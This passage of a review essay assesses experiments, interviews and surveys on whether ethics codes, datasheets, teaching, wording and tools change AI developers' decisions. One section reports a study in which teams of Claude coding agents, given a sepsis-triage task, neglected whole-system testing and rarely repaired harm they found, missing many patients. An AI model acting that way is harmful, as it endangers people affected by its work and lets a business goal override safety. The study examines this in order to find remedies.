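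The other reason is that the samples were small. In the scenario about a responsibility to report something, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code chose the action labelled A (71.4%), against 33 of the 56 in the control group (58.9%). The gap is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.714 × 0.286/49 + 0.589 × 0.411/56), or about 9.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 31. The code could therefore have made people much more likely to choose A, or slightly less likely.

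The same calculation gives equally wide intervals for other scenarios:

| Scenario (professionals) | Chose A with the code | Chose A in the control group | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 71% | 50% | +21 | +3 to +40 |
| Responsibility to report | 71% | 59% | +12 | −6 to +31 |
| Software that evades a test | 43% | 38% | +5 | −13 to +24 |
| Collecting user data | 31% | 39% | −9 | −27 to +9 |

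The interval for intellectual property excludes zero, so that gap would be significant if it were the only one tested (p ≈ .02). But across 11 independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is 43% even if the code of ethics has no effect (1 − 0.95¹¹). McNamara and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction for multiple tests, after which the gap was no longer significant. The correction was appropriate, though it also made real effects harder to detect.

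If 59% of professionals would choose A without the code, the code would have to raise that share to about 84% for an experiment with groups of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even before the correction. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of 12.5 points, the experiment would have needed about 225 professionals in each group. Combining each person's 11 answers into a single score might also have revealed a small but consistent effect, but someone would first have had to decide which answer to each scenario was more ethical.

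The code had more room to affect participants' choices in some scenarios than in others. The researchers preferred scenarios on which people in a pilot had disagreed, since people don't need a code to make an obvious choice. But they kept the one about the hard drive because it resembled a well-known legal dispute between Waymo and Uber. In that scenario, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late, which left the code little room to improve the result. Every scenario also presented participants with a ready-made dilemma, so the experiment can't show whether a code helps developers notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

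### The students who remembered Dieselgate

One scenario resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. After the questionnaire, participants could report any news stories they had recognised. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal had said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013).

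McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with an infamous case might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. The idea is plausible, but this finding is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide which students had heard of the scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or know more about what happens to companies that cheat. The order of the questions could also matter, since a student who had just agreed to write the software might not have wanted to bring up Volkswagen. A fair test would show the news story to a random half of the participants before they answered.

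There seems to be no published replication of the 2018 experiment with other developers. The experiment was itself a replication, in a new field, of a 1998 study by Cleek and Leonard that found no significant effect of corporate codes on business students. But other studies of simulated business decisions found fewer unethical choices when there was a code. Later writers on AI have tended to cite the 2018 null result. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, uses it to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The experiment is weak support for that view because it was too small to rule out an effect of 31 points.

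### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd, whose review of ethical sensitivity covered mostly surveys, ran an experiment closer to ordinary work in July 2020. The 23 participants, eight of them students, worked with machine learning or were learning to, and had an average of three and a half years' experience. They used their own computers and software, and said aloud what they were thinking.

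Their task was to plan a facial recognition system for a national chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All received a description of the project and 171 photographs of faces. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 89% appeared to show white people and about 71% appeared to show men. A system trained on such data may make more mistakes about women and people who aren't white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet describing where the photographs came from and how the collectors selected them. Everyone had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data.

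Boyd then interviewed them, beginning with neutral questions about their plans, then turning to the limits of the data, and asking directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end. This order let Boyd distinguish people who raised an issue unprompted from those who needed a hint or a direct question.

| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
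|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| After the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues earlier and more often. "Earlier" means during the task rather than in the interview, because it was too hard to determine exactly when someone first noticed a problem. The difference, 64% against 33%, is large, but the groups are tiny. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a difference at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

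The participants' behaviour makes it more believable that the datasheet had an effect than the numbers alone do. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement, and the one who didn't was the only person who never mentioned an issue. Of the seven who raised an issue while working, four first did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer had been joking that most of the document was irrelevant, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the data's impact on the people in the photographs. The answer was no. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said, and began to think beyond the technical task.

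The datasheet was unusually frank, however. Boyd had written that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people shown had not necessarily consented, so participants could find two of the main problems by reading it. A company's own datasheet might be less candid. But about half the times the datasheet prompted someone to notice an issue, they were reading a technical passage, such as how the collectors had sampled the photographs, so a document may help even where it doesn't mention ethics.

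The control group also shows that simply asking engineers about ethical issues can prompt them to name some. By the end of the interview, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one, though some may have noticed it earlier and thought it wasn't relevant to the task. Boyd suggests that organisations could ask developers about ethical issues at intervals irregular enough that answering "no" doesn't become a habit. A datasheet has the advantage that it can prompt developers to consider these issues when nobody is there to ask about them.

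Few participants decided what to do about an issue before the interviewer asked, so Boyd could not compare the two groups on this. In the interviews, many participants wanted a better mix of faces, but some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and two wanted whatever mix would make the system equally accurate for everyone. One participant considered darkening the skin in existing photographs, then rejected the idea because facial features differ too. Many worried about privacy or consent, but only two suggested doing anything about it.

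All four people who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet, which may have given them the confidence to reject the data. But the one person who considered stopping the project did not have one. The session ended with a plan, so nobody had to tell a client that the photographs were unusable.

### Farsight and the number of harms people can think of

Farsight is a tool for people who build AI features by writing prompts for a language model. It automatically generates suggestions from the user's prompt, listing possible uses of the feature, the people each use might affect and the ways it might harm them. It also displays reports of related incidents. *Farsight* (2024) describes an experiment with 42 people at Google who write such prompts, most of whom had limited experience of responsible AI work.

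The researchers randomly assigned 14 participants to Farsight, 14 to a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 to a written guide that combined existing advice on imagining harms. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the possible harms of an email summariser. They then used their assigned tool or guide to consider a system for detecting toxic text. Finally, they listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help. This last exercise tested whether they had learned anything they could still apply on their own, at least a few minutes later.

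On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, while those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The guide users had just as much practice, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers tested whether each group had changed, but not whether the changes differed between groups. Still, the gaps are large enough that Farsight probably helped people list more harms than the guide did.

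The researchers had asked for as many harms as possible, so developers could have lengthened their lists with far-fetched ones. Seven people with experience of responsible AI therefore rated how likely and how severe the harms were, with three ratings for each harm. Four of the seven had co-written the paper, but the rating sheets didn't show which tool a participant had used. The ratings did not change significantly for any group.

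The raters barely agreed with each other, so the data can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the quality of the harms stayed the same. Agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, a real rise or fall in quality could easily go undetected. The disagreement is also a practical problem for companies, because a team with a longer list of harms may not know where to start if experienced reviewers can't agree on which ones are serious.

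The recordings provide some evidence that participants' thinking changed. At first, most participants began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who might use the feature and for what. This happened with all three tools, including the guide, although Farsight had the strongest effect. One participant said their attention had moved from protecting the company to considering its users.

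Some participants also proposed changes without being asked. After seeing possible harms from the toxicity detector, two said people should be able to appeal if it removed their posts, and another said they would reconsider whether to continue developing the feature. An ethics-by-design framework should produce decisions like these, but the participants were talking about someone else's hypothetical product.

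### Ethics teaching in computing courses

Teaching ethics could have a more lasting effect than a tool because developers can take what they learn from one project to the next. But evaluations of it mostly rely on students' self-reports. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, criticises the assumption that more ethics teaching will produce more ethical practitioners. It also notes that students may conclude that ethics is unnecessary if the most desirable jobs reward only technical skill.

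In one of the larger controlled studies, Diane Horton and colleagues added two ethics modules to an early programming course at the University of Toronto in 2021. The modules covered contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and students had to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy. According to a reader's notes on the paper, 217 students took the modules and 624 students in a different course did not. Before and after the modules, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

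The average score, out of a possible 42, rose from 28.14 to 32.39 for students who took the modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 for the others. Students who took the modules therefore gained 3.9 points more, or about two-thirds of a point per question. The similar starting scores make the comparison more credible, but the researchers did not assign students at random, and the comparison group had a higher proportion of women (38% against 24%). The scale also measures confidence rather than ability, so a student could become more confident about recognising ethical issues without recognising any more of them.

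The same team has since looked at longer-term effects. Abstracts in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* describe a 2023 study in which a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, seemed enough to sustain students' positive attitudes. In a 2024 study, the researchers asked whether students went on to learn more about ethics on their own, recognised ethical issues during work placements, and thought the modules had helped. The results were encouraging, but the researchers say these questions need further assessment. Placements are a good place to look for effects, but a student's opinion that a module helped does not show what the student did.

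Other evaluations are encouraging too. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from a programme at Northeastern University that builds ethics modules into computer science courses, but warns that the popularity of such modules has grown faster than the evidence for their benefits. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that students who had completed ethics courses rated themselves higher on scales including personal effectiveness, after allowing for demographic differences. But students who choose an ethics course may have felt more effective to begin with.

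A newer approach uses AI systems as discussion partners. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, divided 45 science and engineering undergraduates into 15 groups of three. Each group joined three AI characters, representing care, duty and practicality, in an online discussion run by a fourth AI. The students played engineers designing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. Over about an hour, they identified the people it might affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's points of view, picked out the main problems and proposed solutions.

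Students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and immediately after the hour-long exercise. Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences, both very large gains. But the questionnaire included statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions", and the exercise had just asked students to do that. The higher ratings might reflect a new ability, a fresh memory of the exercise or a wish to please.

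Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the system's effect from novelty or general learning. They explain that a fair control group is hard to design, because removing the AI characters halves the size of the discussion, while replacing them with people changes more than one thing at once. This makes it hard to isolate what the AI characters add, but researchers could still test whether the whole session works by having a random half of the students answer a questionnaire about an unfamiliar product before taking part and the other half afterwards.

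The discussions may also have been poor practice for disagreements at work, where a developer who objects to a launch date has to risk questioning colleagues. Students complained that the AI characters accepted almost everything they said, and rated these characters below their human peers. Yet students put 59 of their 74 questions to the AI characters, partly because questioning another student felt riskier.

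Results can look different when researchers use a test instead of self-ratings. *Engineering ethical curricula* used the Defining Issues Test, a standard measure of moral reasoning, to compare an ethics course, an engineering course with an ethics module and a control class. The module brought no improvement, and students on the full course did not improve significantly more than the control class. The study doesn't refute the Toronto result, because it tested engineering students on moral reasoning rather than on noticing issues in software, but it does suggest that researchers should not treat greater confidence as a sign of better judgement.

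### From noticing to doing

Developers can notice a problem, object to it and still not prevent it. McNamara and colleagues point out that engineers at Volkswagen complained to management about the emissions software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. Those engineers would have scored well on a test of whether they noticed the problem, and might also have scored well on a questionnaire that asked whether they would speak up.

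People's stated values may be a poor guide even to what they say they would do. In the ACM experiment, 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Yet 42 of the 105 said they would write the test-evading software, so at least 37 people gave both answers.

Researchers have practical reasons for measuring intentions rather than actions. Pilot interviews for the ACM experiment showed that people might not remember their own ethical decisions at work, or might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face. Effects on what people do also tend to be smaller than effects on what they notice, and so harder to detect. Suppose that datasheets really raise the share of engineers who notice an issue from 33% to 64%, as in Boyd's experiment. If half of those who notice an issue propose a change, and half of those who propose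 one carry it out, the share who act rises only from about 8% to 16%. An experiment would need nearly 300 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Boyd's groups had 11 and 12.

Those two halves are guesses, and the real proportions probably depend on the workplace. One of Boyd's participants said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." A Farsight participant said developers had few incentives to think about harms. An experiment on what developers do would therefore have to give them a system to build, the power to change it, and a reason not to change it, such as a deadline.

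## Experiments on what developers produce

Researchers can have developers make something and inspect the result, instead of asking them what they would do. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment by a group at Columbia University in which about 400 machine-learning engineers each built a model under randomly assigned conditions. The researchers measured how accurate and how biased the models were.

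### One prediction task, four conditions

About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31% had been software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years.

The engineers built models to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. They trained the models on part of the OECD's international survey of adult skills, then applied them to 20,000 other people whose real scores the researchers knew. This produced 8.2 million predictions. But predictions from the same model share its faults, so the strength of the experiment's evidence depends on the number of engineers, which was about 100 per condition if the groups were equal.

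The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- *Biased data.* The training sample had a realistic selection problem. This was the control group.
- *Representative data.* The sample had no such problem.
- *Biased data and a reminder.* Engineers also received a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- *Biased data, a reminder and guidance.* Engineers received the same reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

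In the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) explain that the selection problem worked against women. They also planned to vary incentives within each group. Some students would need a more accurate model than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement.

The researchers measured bias in two ways. They compared predictions with real scores, and they altered only the sex on a person's application to see whether the prediction changed, a check that Dainow and Brey's framework also allows for. The two measures can give different results. A model that never uses sex will pass the second check, but it can still underestimate women's scores if it predicts lower scores for people who have worked part-time, as more women than men have.

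### Better data and harder work

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and about one-third of that benefit came from the engineers' behaviour. They spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues think good data make an extra hour of work more worthwhile.

The one-third estimate is less certain than the overall effect of the data. The researchers randomly assigned data and incentives, but engineers chose their own hours, so estimating the part due to effort takes further assumptions. The researchers' four-page summary gives no other effect sizes, only the direction of the other results.

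*Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), a report on a talk by Cowgill, attributes some of the bias to "biased programmers". It explains this bias by the way data, effort and incentives reinforce one another, rather than by prejudice. The experiment provided no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code.

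Engineers from the same demographic group, especially those of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore worked better than averaging two men's. If two models have errors of the same size, averaging them multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between their errors. In a hypothetical example, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the squared error by 10%, while a correlation of 0.4 reduces it by 30%. A mixed group can therefore do better even if none of its members is less biased than anyone else. However, the researchers only combined finished predictions, and a real team that has to agree on one model might lose this advantage.

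### The reminder and the guidance

The reminder is the closest thing in this experiment to an ethics card. Engineers who received it built more accurate models, but mainly because the models' predictions varied less, not because the predictions were less biased.

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and five engineers' models predict 230, 240, 250, 260 and 270. On average, these predictions are ten points too low. The models of five engineers who have read a reminder might predict 240, 245, 250, 255 and 260. The average squared error falls from 300 to 150, but the predictions are still ten points too low on average.

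So a reminder about bias may make engineers more careful in general without getting them to fix the bias. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the reminder reduced bias. Similarly, in the trial of ethical user stories, students with ECCOLA cards wrote better stories but were no more likely to address the subjects on the cards.

The fourth group received technical guidance as well as the third group's reminder, so the difference between the two groups comes from the guidance. Engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the resulting models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly.

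The engineers who understood the guidance may have been better engineers to begin with, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems. A company might do better to build the correction into its software or have a reviewer check that engineers have applied it, but the experiment tested neither approach.

Unlike many developers, these engineers also had a personal incentive to reduce bias. The researchers scored the models on a representative sample of people, so a student who corrected for the skewed sample could expect a better grade. The hypothetical hiring team has no such test, and its client may never find out about the qualified women the model rejected. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what engineers do when making a model fairer also makes it more accurate, but it doesn't test Hagendorff's claim that developers set principles aside when following them is against their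 interests.

### Value-based planning and product roadmaps

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared two ways of making decisions about a product before anyone trains a model. One was the product roadmap, a plan of future features based on new technology, competitors and customers' needs. The other was the three questions behind IEEE 7000, which concern benefits and harms, effects on character, and principles worth protecting.

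The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Each worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system. The telemedicine students worked in teams, so there were 54 sets of plans. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students made a roadmap for their product. Several weeks later, after six hours on the three ethical theories, they planned the same product again using the ethical questions. The researchers counted each idea only the first time a participant mentioned it.

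| Average per individual or team | Product roadmap | Ethical questions (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Ideas connected with a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Kinds of value | 2.1 | 4.3 |

None of the 54 roadmaps mentioned a possible harm. When working with the ethical questions, participants realised that couriers might become exhausted and feel powerless, and that constant play with a digital toy might hold back a child's creativity. In the roadmaps, 62% of the value ideas were technical, such as ease of use and IT security, compared with 5% under the ethical questions. The share about individuals, such as their free time or control, rose from 19% to 51%. Participants still thought about business, with economic values making up about 15% of the ideas in one case and 14% in the other.

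Environmental ideas made up none of the roadmap ideas and 1% of those from the other method. Using three broad ethical theories can evidently still leave a gap, which a checklist item on the environment might have filled.

The contrast between zero harms and ten is less impressive than it looks because only the ethical task told students to list harms. A third group told simply to list possible harms, without any ethical theory, might have done just as well. Everyone also made the roadmap first, so they knew the product better when they reached the ethical questions. Discarding repeated ideas worked against the ethical questions, since students had often already put the obvious ideas in their roadmaps, but it doesn't cancel out the extra experience and teaching. Spiekermann also helped write the standard behind the questions.

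The students had to propose a product feature for each value, which goes further than noticing a problem, but nobody built the features or judged how useful they would be. Bednar and Spiekermann treat every value idea as potentially relevant, but a company with time for only three would want to know whether its best three had improved.

### How an advertising network words its question

Developers who earn money from advertising can often choose between personalised ads, which rely on data about users, and non-personalised ones. This single setting can affect the privacy of everyone who uses an app. In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) tested whether the wording of the choice affects which one developers pick.

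Researchers recruited 400 people with app development experience, who imagined being shareholders in a small software company. Each participant set up the advertising for a finance app and a game using an imaginary ad network's assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six wordings.

| What the wording emphasised | Chose non-personalised ads | Odds ratio against neutral wording (95% interval) |
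|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 31% | – |
| Higher or lower revenue | 25% | 0.50 (0.19–1.33) |
| A label that users would see in the app store | 39% | 1.38 (0.54–3.50) |
| Higher revenue or higher user privacy | 45% | 2.48 (0.97–6.35) |
| Restricted or unrestricted data processing | 51% | 3.45 (1.32–8.98) |
| Higher or lower user privacy | 69% | 11.06 (3.97–30.75) |

Tahaei and colleagues write that the privacy wording made participants 11.06 times more likely to choose non-personalised ads, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model. The share of such choices slightly more than doubled, from 31% to 69%, which is still a large effect for a few words.

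The effect was smaller when the wording mentioned revenue as well as privacy. With that wording, 45% chose non-personalised ads, and the difference from the neutral wording narrowly missed statistical significance. That version also left out the description of the data that personalised ads use, so the mention of revenue may not explain the whole drop. One participant who chose non-personalised ads had "waffled back and forth" and suggested that a higher payout would have changed the decision.

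The app store label was a small test of whether people choose more carefully when others can see their choices. It made no significant difference, but the interval around the estimate is wide, and the users who would have seen the label were hypothetical.

The income was also hypothetical. The researchers varied only the wording, not which option was preselected. Tahaei and Vaniea went through the guidance of four popular ad networks with an experienced Android developer and found that sample code and settings often had privacy-unfriendly defaults. An ad network could test the effect of defaults by randomly changing the preselected option for real developers and recording how many keep it.

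Some researchers have begun to use developers' own apps. Akgul and Mazurek (2026), in *Nudging Developers Toward Privacy*, surveyed 42 app developers about reports that summarised what real users had written about privacy in reviews of their apps. The aim was to get developers to plan improvements, but they may still put other work ahead of those plans.

### Pressures that these tasks left out

Cowgill and Tahaei assigned conditions at random, so they have much better grounds for claiming a causal effect than anyone who has studied RESOLVEDD or ECCOLA in use. But each of them examined a single value, and promoting one value can undermine another. For example, wording that emphasises privacy might persuade the hiring team to delete applicants' sex from its records. Researchers who measured only privacy would record an improvement, even though the team could no longer find out that its model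 favours men.

None of the participants had an employer who wanted the opposite result, either. A teacher marked the bootcamp students' work using a clear scheme, and half of the app developers finished the survey within 13 minutes. Nobody had to defend a correction for months while colleagues kept changing the system. Engineers with representative data chose to work longer on their models, but a manager might have told them to spend that time on something else.

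### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now write much of the code that developers used to write, so how agents divide the work also affects the product. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which safety conflicted with a business goal, and compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of Anthropic's Claude, usually with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

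One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases.

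With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. On the second task, recommending news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A more capable model therefore did not reliably make a team safer or less safe.

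Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder concentrated on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on patient records. When an agent in a team discovered that the program was missing patients, it was also less likely to try to fix it. About 84% of the difference between single agents and teams disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair. But they used another AI model to judge this from transcripts and told it each run's result beforehand, which may have influenced its judgements. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap on the news task less well.

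The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. A group chat helped somewhat with some models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most dependable arrangement, the project manager wrote a safety specification for all the coding agents and made one of them the safety lead, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher for teams with both measures than for ordinary teams, after allowing for differences between models. A safety lead alone added 26 points and a specification alone added 15, but neither worked consistently across models.

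"Safer" has a narrow meaning in these results, since a program that treated all 100 patients, at a cost of $4,000 each, would get a perfect safety score. The researchers therefore used the single agent as their target, reasoning that it shows how a fully informed decision-maker would balance safety against cost.

Human teams may well have the same weakness, since the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people, including 1960s experiments on bystanders in emergencies. The remedies are less certain to work for people. An agent can rewrite a colleague's code without damaging a friendship or a career, but a human safety lead might report to the manager who promised the launch date. Agents are also trained to follow instructions closely, while most of Cowgill's engineers did not follow their guidance.

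Conversation may also help people more than it helped the agents. The RESOLVEDD students preferred conversation to the nine steps, and a human developer might raise an awkward question over lunch that an agent would not raise in a group chat. The weak results for group chat are therefore no reason for human teams to stop holding ethics discussions.

The findings apply more directly to developers who already hand their coding to several agents, at least if those agents run on Claude. Some developers put ethics statements in the files that instruct their coding agents. The sepsis evidence suggests they would also benefit from making one agent responsible for testing the whole system and giving it permission to fix the problems it finds.

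## Interviews and surveys inside companies

Experiments usually leave out managers, promotions and launch dates, so researchers have mostly studied these by asking the people who deal with them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review from August 2026, covers 161 studies of AI practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two used controlled experiments. Most of the studies are about responsible AI work in general, so they reveal more about what gets in the way of an ethics-by-design framework than about what a particular one achieves.

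The nine reviewers read every paper without help from generative AI. All of them had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five work at Microsoft Research. They know the field well, but they are partly summarising their own work.

### What has changed since 2019

The reviewers see progress in several areas:

| | Studies up to about 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers didn't think fairness or explainability had anything to do with their work | Developers outside specialist roles can also explain why these matter |
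| Roles | Individual enthusiasts did the work on their own initiative | Some companies employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts |
| Fairness testing | Rare or improvised, often after a public complaint | Some companies have set procedures, and some developers test out of habit |
| Toolkits | Many participants had never used one | Many use them at work and adapt them |
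| Documentation | Often missing, and seldom rewarded | Part of some people's performance targets |

Most of these comparisons are between different people at different companies, so they can suggest a trend where there is none. Suppose 80% of developers at large technology companies know about fairness testing, compared with 30% of developers elsewhere. An early study that draws a fifth of its participants from large companies will find that 40% know about it, and a later study that draws three-fifths from them will find 60%, even though nobody has learned anything. In 2024, for example, Oldfield and colleagues found that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, but they acknowledged that the samples and study designs differed.

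Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and went back to the same people in 2023. They thought that people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. A change in the sample can't explain that answer, but it is still an impression, and people who agree to two interviews may not be typical of the field.

The findings on roles and toolkits are easier to believe, because people are unlikely to be wrong about their own job or the software they use. Whether the change extends beyond Western companies is less certain. The reviewers counted 130 of the 161 studies as including participants from the United States and only nine as including participants from Asia, though elsewhere they put the American share at 38% without explaining the difference. In several studies, Asian practitioners were enthusiastic about new technology and had little concern about its ethics.

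The studies are also mostly about models that predict or classify. Few deal with generative AI, and the reviewers name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study.

### Fairness tools in the wrong hands

More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack the expertise they need. A practitioner can therefore use a fairness toolkit and get the wrong answer.

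A common mistake is to delete the sensitive attribute. Deng, the review's first author, and colleagues found in 2022 that people who considered sex a sensitive attribute tried to remove bias by dropping or ignoring that attribute. This often fails because other information can stand in for sex. In the hiring example, suppose 40% of qualified women have a career break, compared with 10% of qualified men. A model that never uses sex might select 80% of qualified people without a break and 20% of those with one. It would select 74% of the qualified men but only 56% of the qualified women.

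Another mistake is to pick whichever metric looks good. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it suited their model. They then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

Suppose, for example, that half of the original hiring model's 1,000 monthly applicants are men, and that it puts 150 men and 150 women above the cut-off. Men and women then have the same 30% chance of selection, so a team that reported only selection rates could call the model perfectly fair. But the model still selects 75 of the 100 qualified men and only 60 of the 100 qualified women.

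Tools that explain a model's behaviour can also mislead people. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted the tools' charts without fully understanding them, and used them to explain away suspicious results.

Wider use of toolkits is weak evidence that AI systems have become fairer. Misusing a toolkit could be worse than not testing at all, because a team that knows it hasn't tested may stay cautious. Technical guidance on bias likewise backfired in Cowgill's experiment.

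Generative AI makes such mistakes more likely. A team building a hiring model can at least compare the people the model selects with those it rejects. A chatbot produces many kinds of text for people its developers may know nothing about, and practitioners have told researchers that they struggle to say what a fair output would be.

### What companies reward

Training might solve the lack of expertise if companies made time for it, but more than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Because this is a count of papers over the whole period, it doesn't measure how many companies have the problem or whether it has eased.

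The details are consistent across interviews and surveys. People who test for fairness or privacy problems often have to work to a product team's timetable, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Managers tend to assign engineers to the main product first, and leaders often resist responsible AI work that would delay a launch. Start-ups find it even harder to spare people and time.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable for the work, that incentives worked against it, and that decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. The interviewees wanted companies to count effects on society among their results. Participants in a workshop at a machine-learning conference discussed the early findings and recommended that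 people at several levels of a company be able to veto a product, though the study did not test whether vetoes work.

In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed fairness checklists together with practitioners. Do-Ngoc and Carmel summarise the result as showing that a fairness checklist depends on the organisation around it and isn't enough on its own. At that time, practitioners rarely used such checklists in their daily work. In a 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues saw data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items and fitting them into their existing tools. ECCOLA's users adapted their cards in much the same way. Adapting a checklist makes people more likely to use it, but also lets them drop the awkward questions.

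Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues were generally friendly and said they were happy to help. But the ethics staff had little authority of their own, and three things worked against them:

- *Launches.* Product teams were organised around releasing software, so a problem that would take too long to fix might stay unfixed.
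- *Metrics.* Companies rewarded results they could measure, and it is hard to prove the value of a harm that never happened.
- *Reorganisations.* Companies kept reshuffling teams, which broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

The staff therefore had to persuade people one at a time, and those who spoke up about possible harms took a personal risk. Ali and colleagues found this particularly damaging for people from marginalised backgrounds. They also mention a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

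Ali and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but they can't show how common the problems are. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals, so at most about one in six took part. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. Those people may have had worse experiences than the participants, or little to complain about. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, which encourages people to talk about barriers.

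### Product managers and generative AI

The ethics staff in Ali's study spent much of their time trying to win over product managers, whom they saw as the decision-makers. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries.

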